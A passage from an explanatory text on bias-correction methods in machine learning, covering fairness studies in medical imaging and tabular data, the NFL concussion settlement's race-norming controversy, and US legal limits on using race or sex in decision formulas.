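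In medical imaging, the gains have been small. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies on the NIH X-rays and found no significant difference in how much the AUC varied between groups. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested reweighting and a penalty for unequal error rates in software that produces medical images. The penalty reduced bias by sex by a median of 16.5%, which would narrow a 6-point gap to about 5 points.

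Methods that try to improve results for the worst-scoring group without using group labels have also had disappointing results on tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) gives average scores out of 100 across five datasets. An ordinary neural network scored 44.7 for the worst group and 72.1 overall. Three such methods scored 43.2, 45.6 and 47.8 for the worst group, and all three lost 2 to 3 points overall. Uncorrected XGBoost scored 46.0 for the worst group and 72.9 overall, so switching to XGBoost helped that group more than two of the three methods did.

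A correction can also equalise one outcome between groups but leave another unequal. Suppose a lender reweights its data until two groups have equal approval rates. Rejected applicants in one group might still need to earn €2,000 more to qualify, and those in the other €8,000 more. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) compared what rejected applicants in different groups would have to change, using five credit datasets. Making the predictions fairer did not necessarily make these burdens more equal.

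### Race-norming in the NFL settlement

Separate norms are the most direct correction, but they can do harm, as the National Football League's concussion settlement shows. The settlement, approved by a judge in 2015 and in effect from 2017, covered more than 20,000 former players. Those with dementia or other serious impairments could receive millions of dollars. The settlement used tests of memory and other cognitive skills to measure impairment.

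Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, describes how doctors scored each player by comparing his results with those of people of the same race, a practice called *race-norming*. Black people in the reference population had lower average scores, so a Black player had to do worse than a white player to count as impaired. The public terms of the settlement did not mention race-norming, and the instructions for it were in a confidential manual for doctors.

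Suppose healthy white men average 50 on a test and healthy Black men average 44, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If a player counts as impaired when he scores at least 1.5 standard deviations below his group's average, the cut-off is 35 for white players and 29 for Black players. A player who scores 32 is then paid if he is white but not if he is Black.

The NFL argued that the adjustment better estimated how well a player had functioned before his injuries. Neuropsychologists commonly used such adjusted norms. If healthy Black players did average 44, a shared cut-off of 35 would wrongly class 18% of them as impaired, compared with 7% of healthy white players. In ordinary medicine, a false diagnosis of dementia does serious harm.

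But the estimate was reliable only if the comparison group resembled the player. If the difference in averages came from schooling or poverty, a Black player who had been to the same college as his white teammates might have started at 50 like them. Suppose injuries then cut both groups' scores by 12 points. About 38% of the white players would fall below their cut-off of 35, but only 18% of the Black players would fall below theirs of 29. The separate norm would miss more than half of the Black players who scored below 35. Starr holds that separate norms usually have this problem, because racial gaps in health mostly result from social and economic conditions.

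The NFL said doctors were free to decide whether to use race-norming. But some doctors reported pressure from the settlement's administrators, and the league appealed claims in which doctors had not used it, including Najeh Davenport's. In August 2020 court-appointed officials ruled that race-norming was not strictly mandatory but told Davenport's doctor to justify leaving it out. Davenport and another former player, Kevin Henry, then sued the league for racial discrimination.

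Judge Anita Brody dismissed their case in March 2021 on procedural grounds, but ordered the parties to the settlement into mediation over race-norming. After a public campaign that included a petition with 50,000 signatures, the league announced in June 2021 that it would end the practice. In October the parties agreed on a race-neutral scoring method and offered new evaluations to Black players whose claims had failed. By August 2022 the first 61 of them had qualified for payment, and thousands more players could still be retested. The NFL denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on whether race-norming was illegal.

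A player's own results from before his injuries would have been a better baseline than either norm. The league did give draft entrants a cognitive test that was not race-normed, but critics considered it racially biased too.

### Legal limits on using race or sex

Starr argues that the players had a strong case, because the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let accurate statistics about a group justify discrimination that would otherwise be illegal. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), a state defended a higher drinking age for men with drunk-driving statistics in which the accident rate was over ten times as high for young men as for young women. The court struck the law down because it also restricted the many young men who did not drive drunk. In 1996, the court rejected the Virginia Military Institute's exclusion of women, even assuming that most women would not choose its methods.

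The principle mainly protects people against distinctions by race and sex, but the court has sometimes accepted distinctions based on physical differences related to childbearing. Courts have rarely applied it to formulas. Starr describes prosecutors who raised the intelligence scores of Black and Hispanic defendants to match racial norms, which made the defendants eligible for the death penalty. American courts routinely allow lower damages for the death of a Black girl than for the death of a white boy, because the calculation uses average earnings by race and sex.

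Separate thresholds and multicalibration patches can treat two people with identical records differently because of their group, much as race-norming did. Reweighting and worst-group training use group membership only during training, so they are probably easier to defend in court, but they can also be much cruder, as the clinic's 200 extra false alarms show.

The main argument for using race or sex is that leaving them out applies the majority's pattern to everyone. The clinic's original model ignored group membership and missed 24 of the 40 sick minority members. Starr would allow methods that reduce inequality and forbid those that increase it, but acknowledges that the Supreme Court does not make this distinction and has become more hostile to any use of race. On a related difficulty in European law, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) notes that wrong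 predictions that fall mostly on a minority can partly count as harm to a protected group.

However, racial categories combine people who differ greatly, and a separate norm can hide cognitive impairment, as it did in the NFL settlement. When race or sex stands in for something measurable, such as schooling, a developer can often avoid choosing between shared and separate norms by measuring that factor instead. This is harder when nobody knows why the groups differ, as with the differences in lung volume that led to GLI Global.

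All methods that use group membership also depend on someone recording it. A developer could infer it instead, but *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) warns that the law may prohibit this, even if the inference is accurate. It recommends inferring group membership only when the organisation already holds the information lawfully, or within an internal audit that never affects decisions about individuals.
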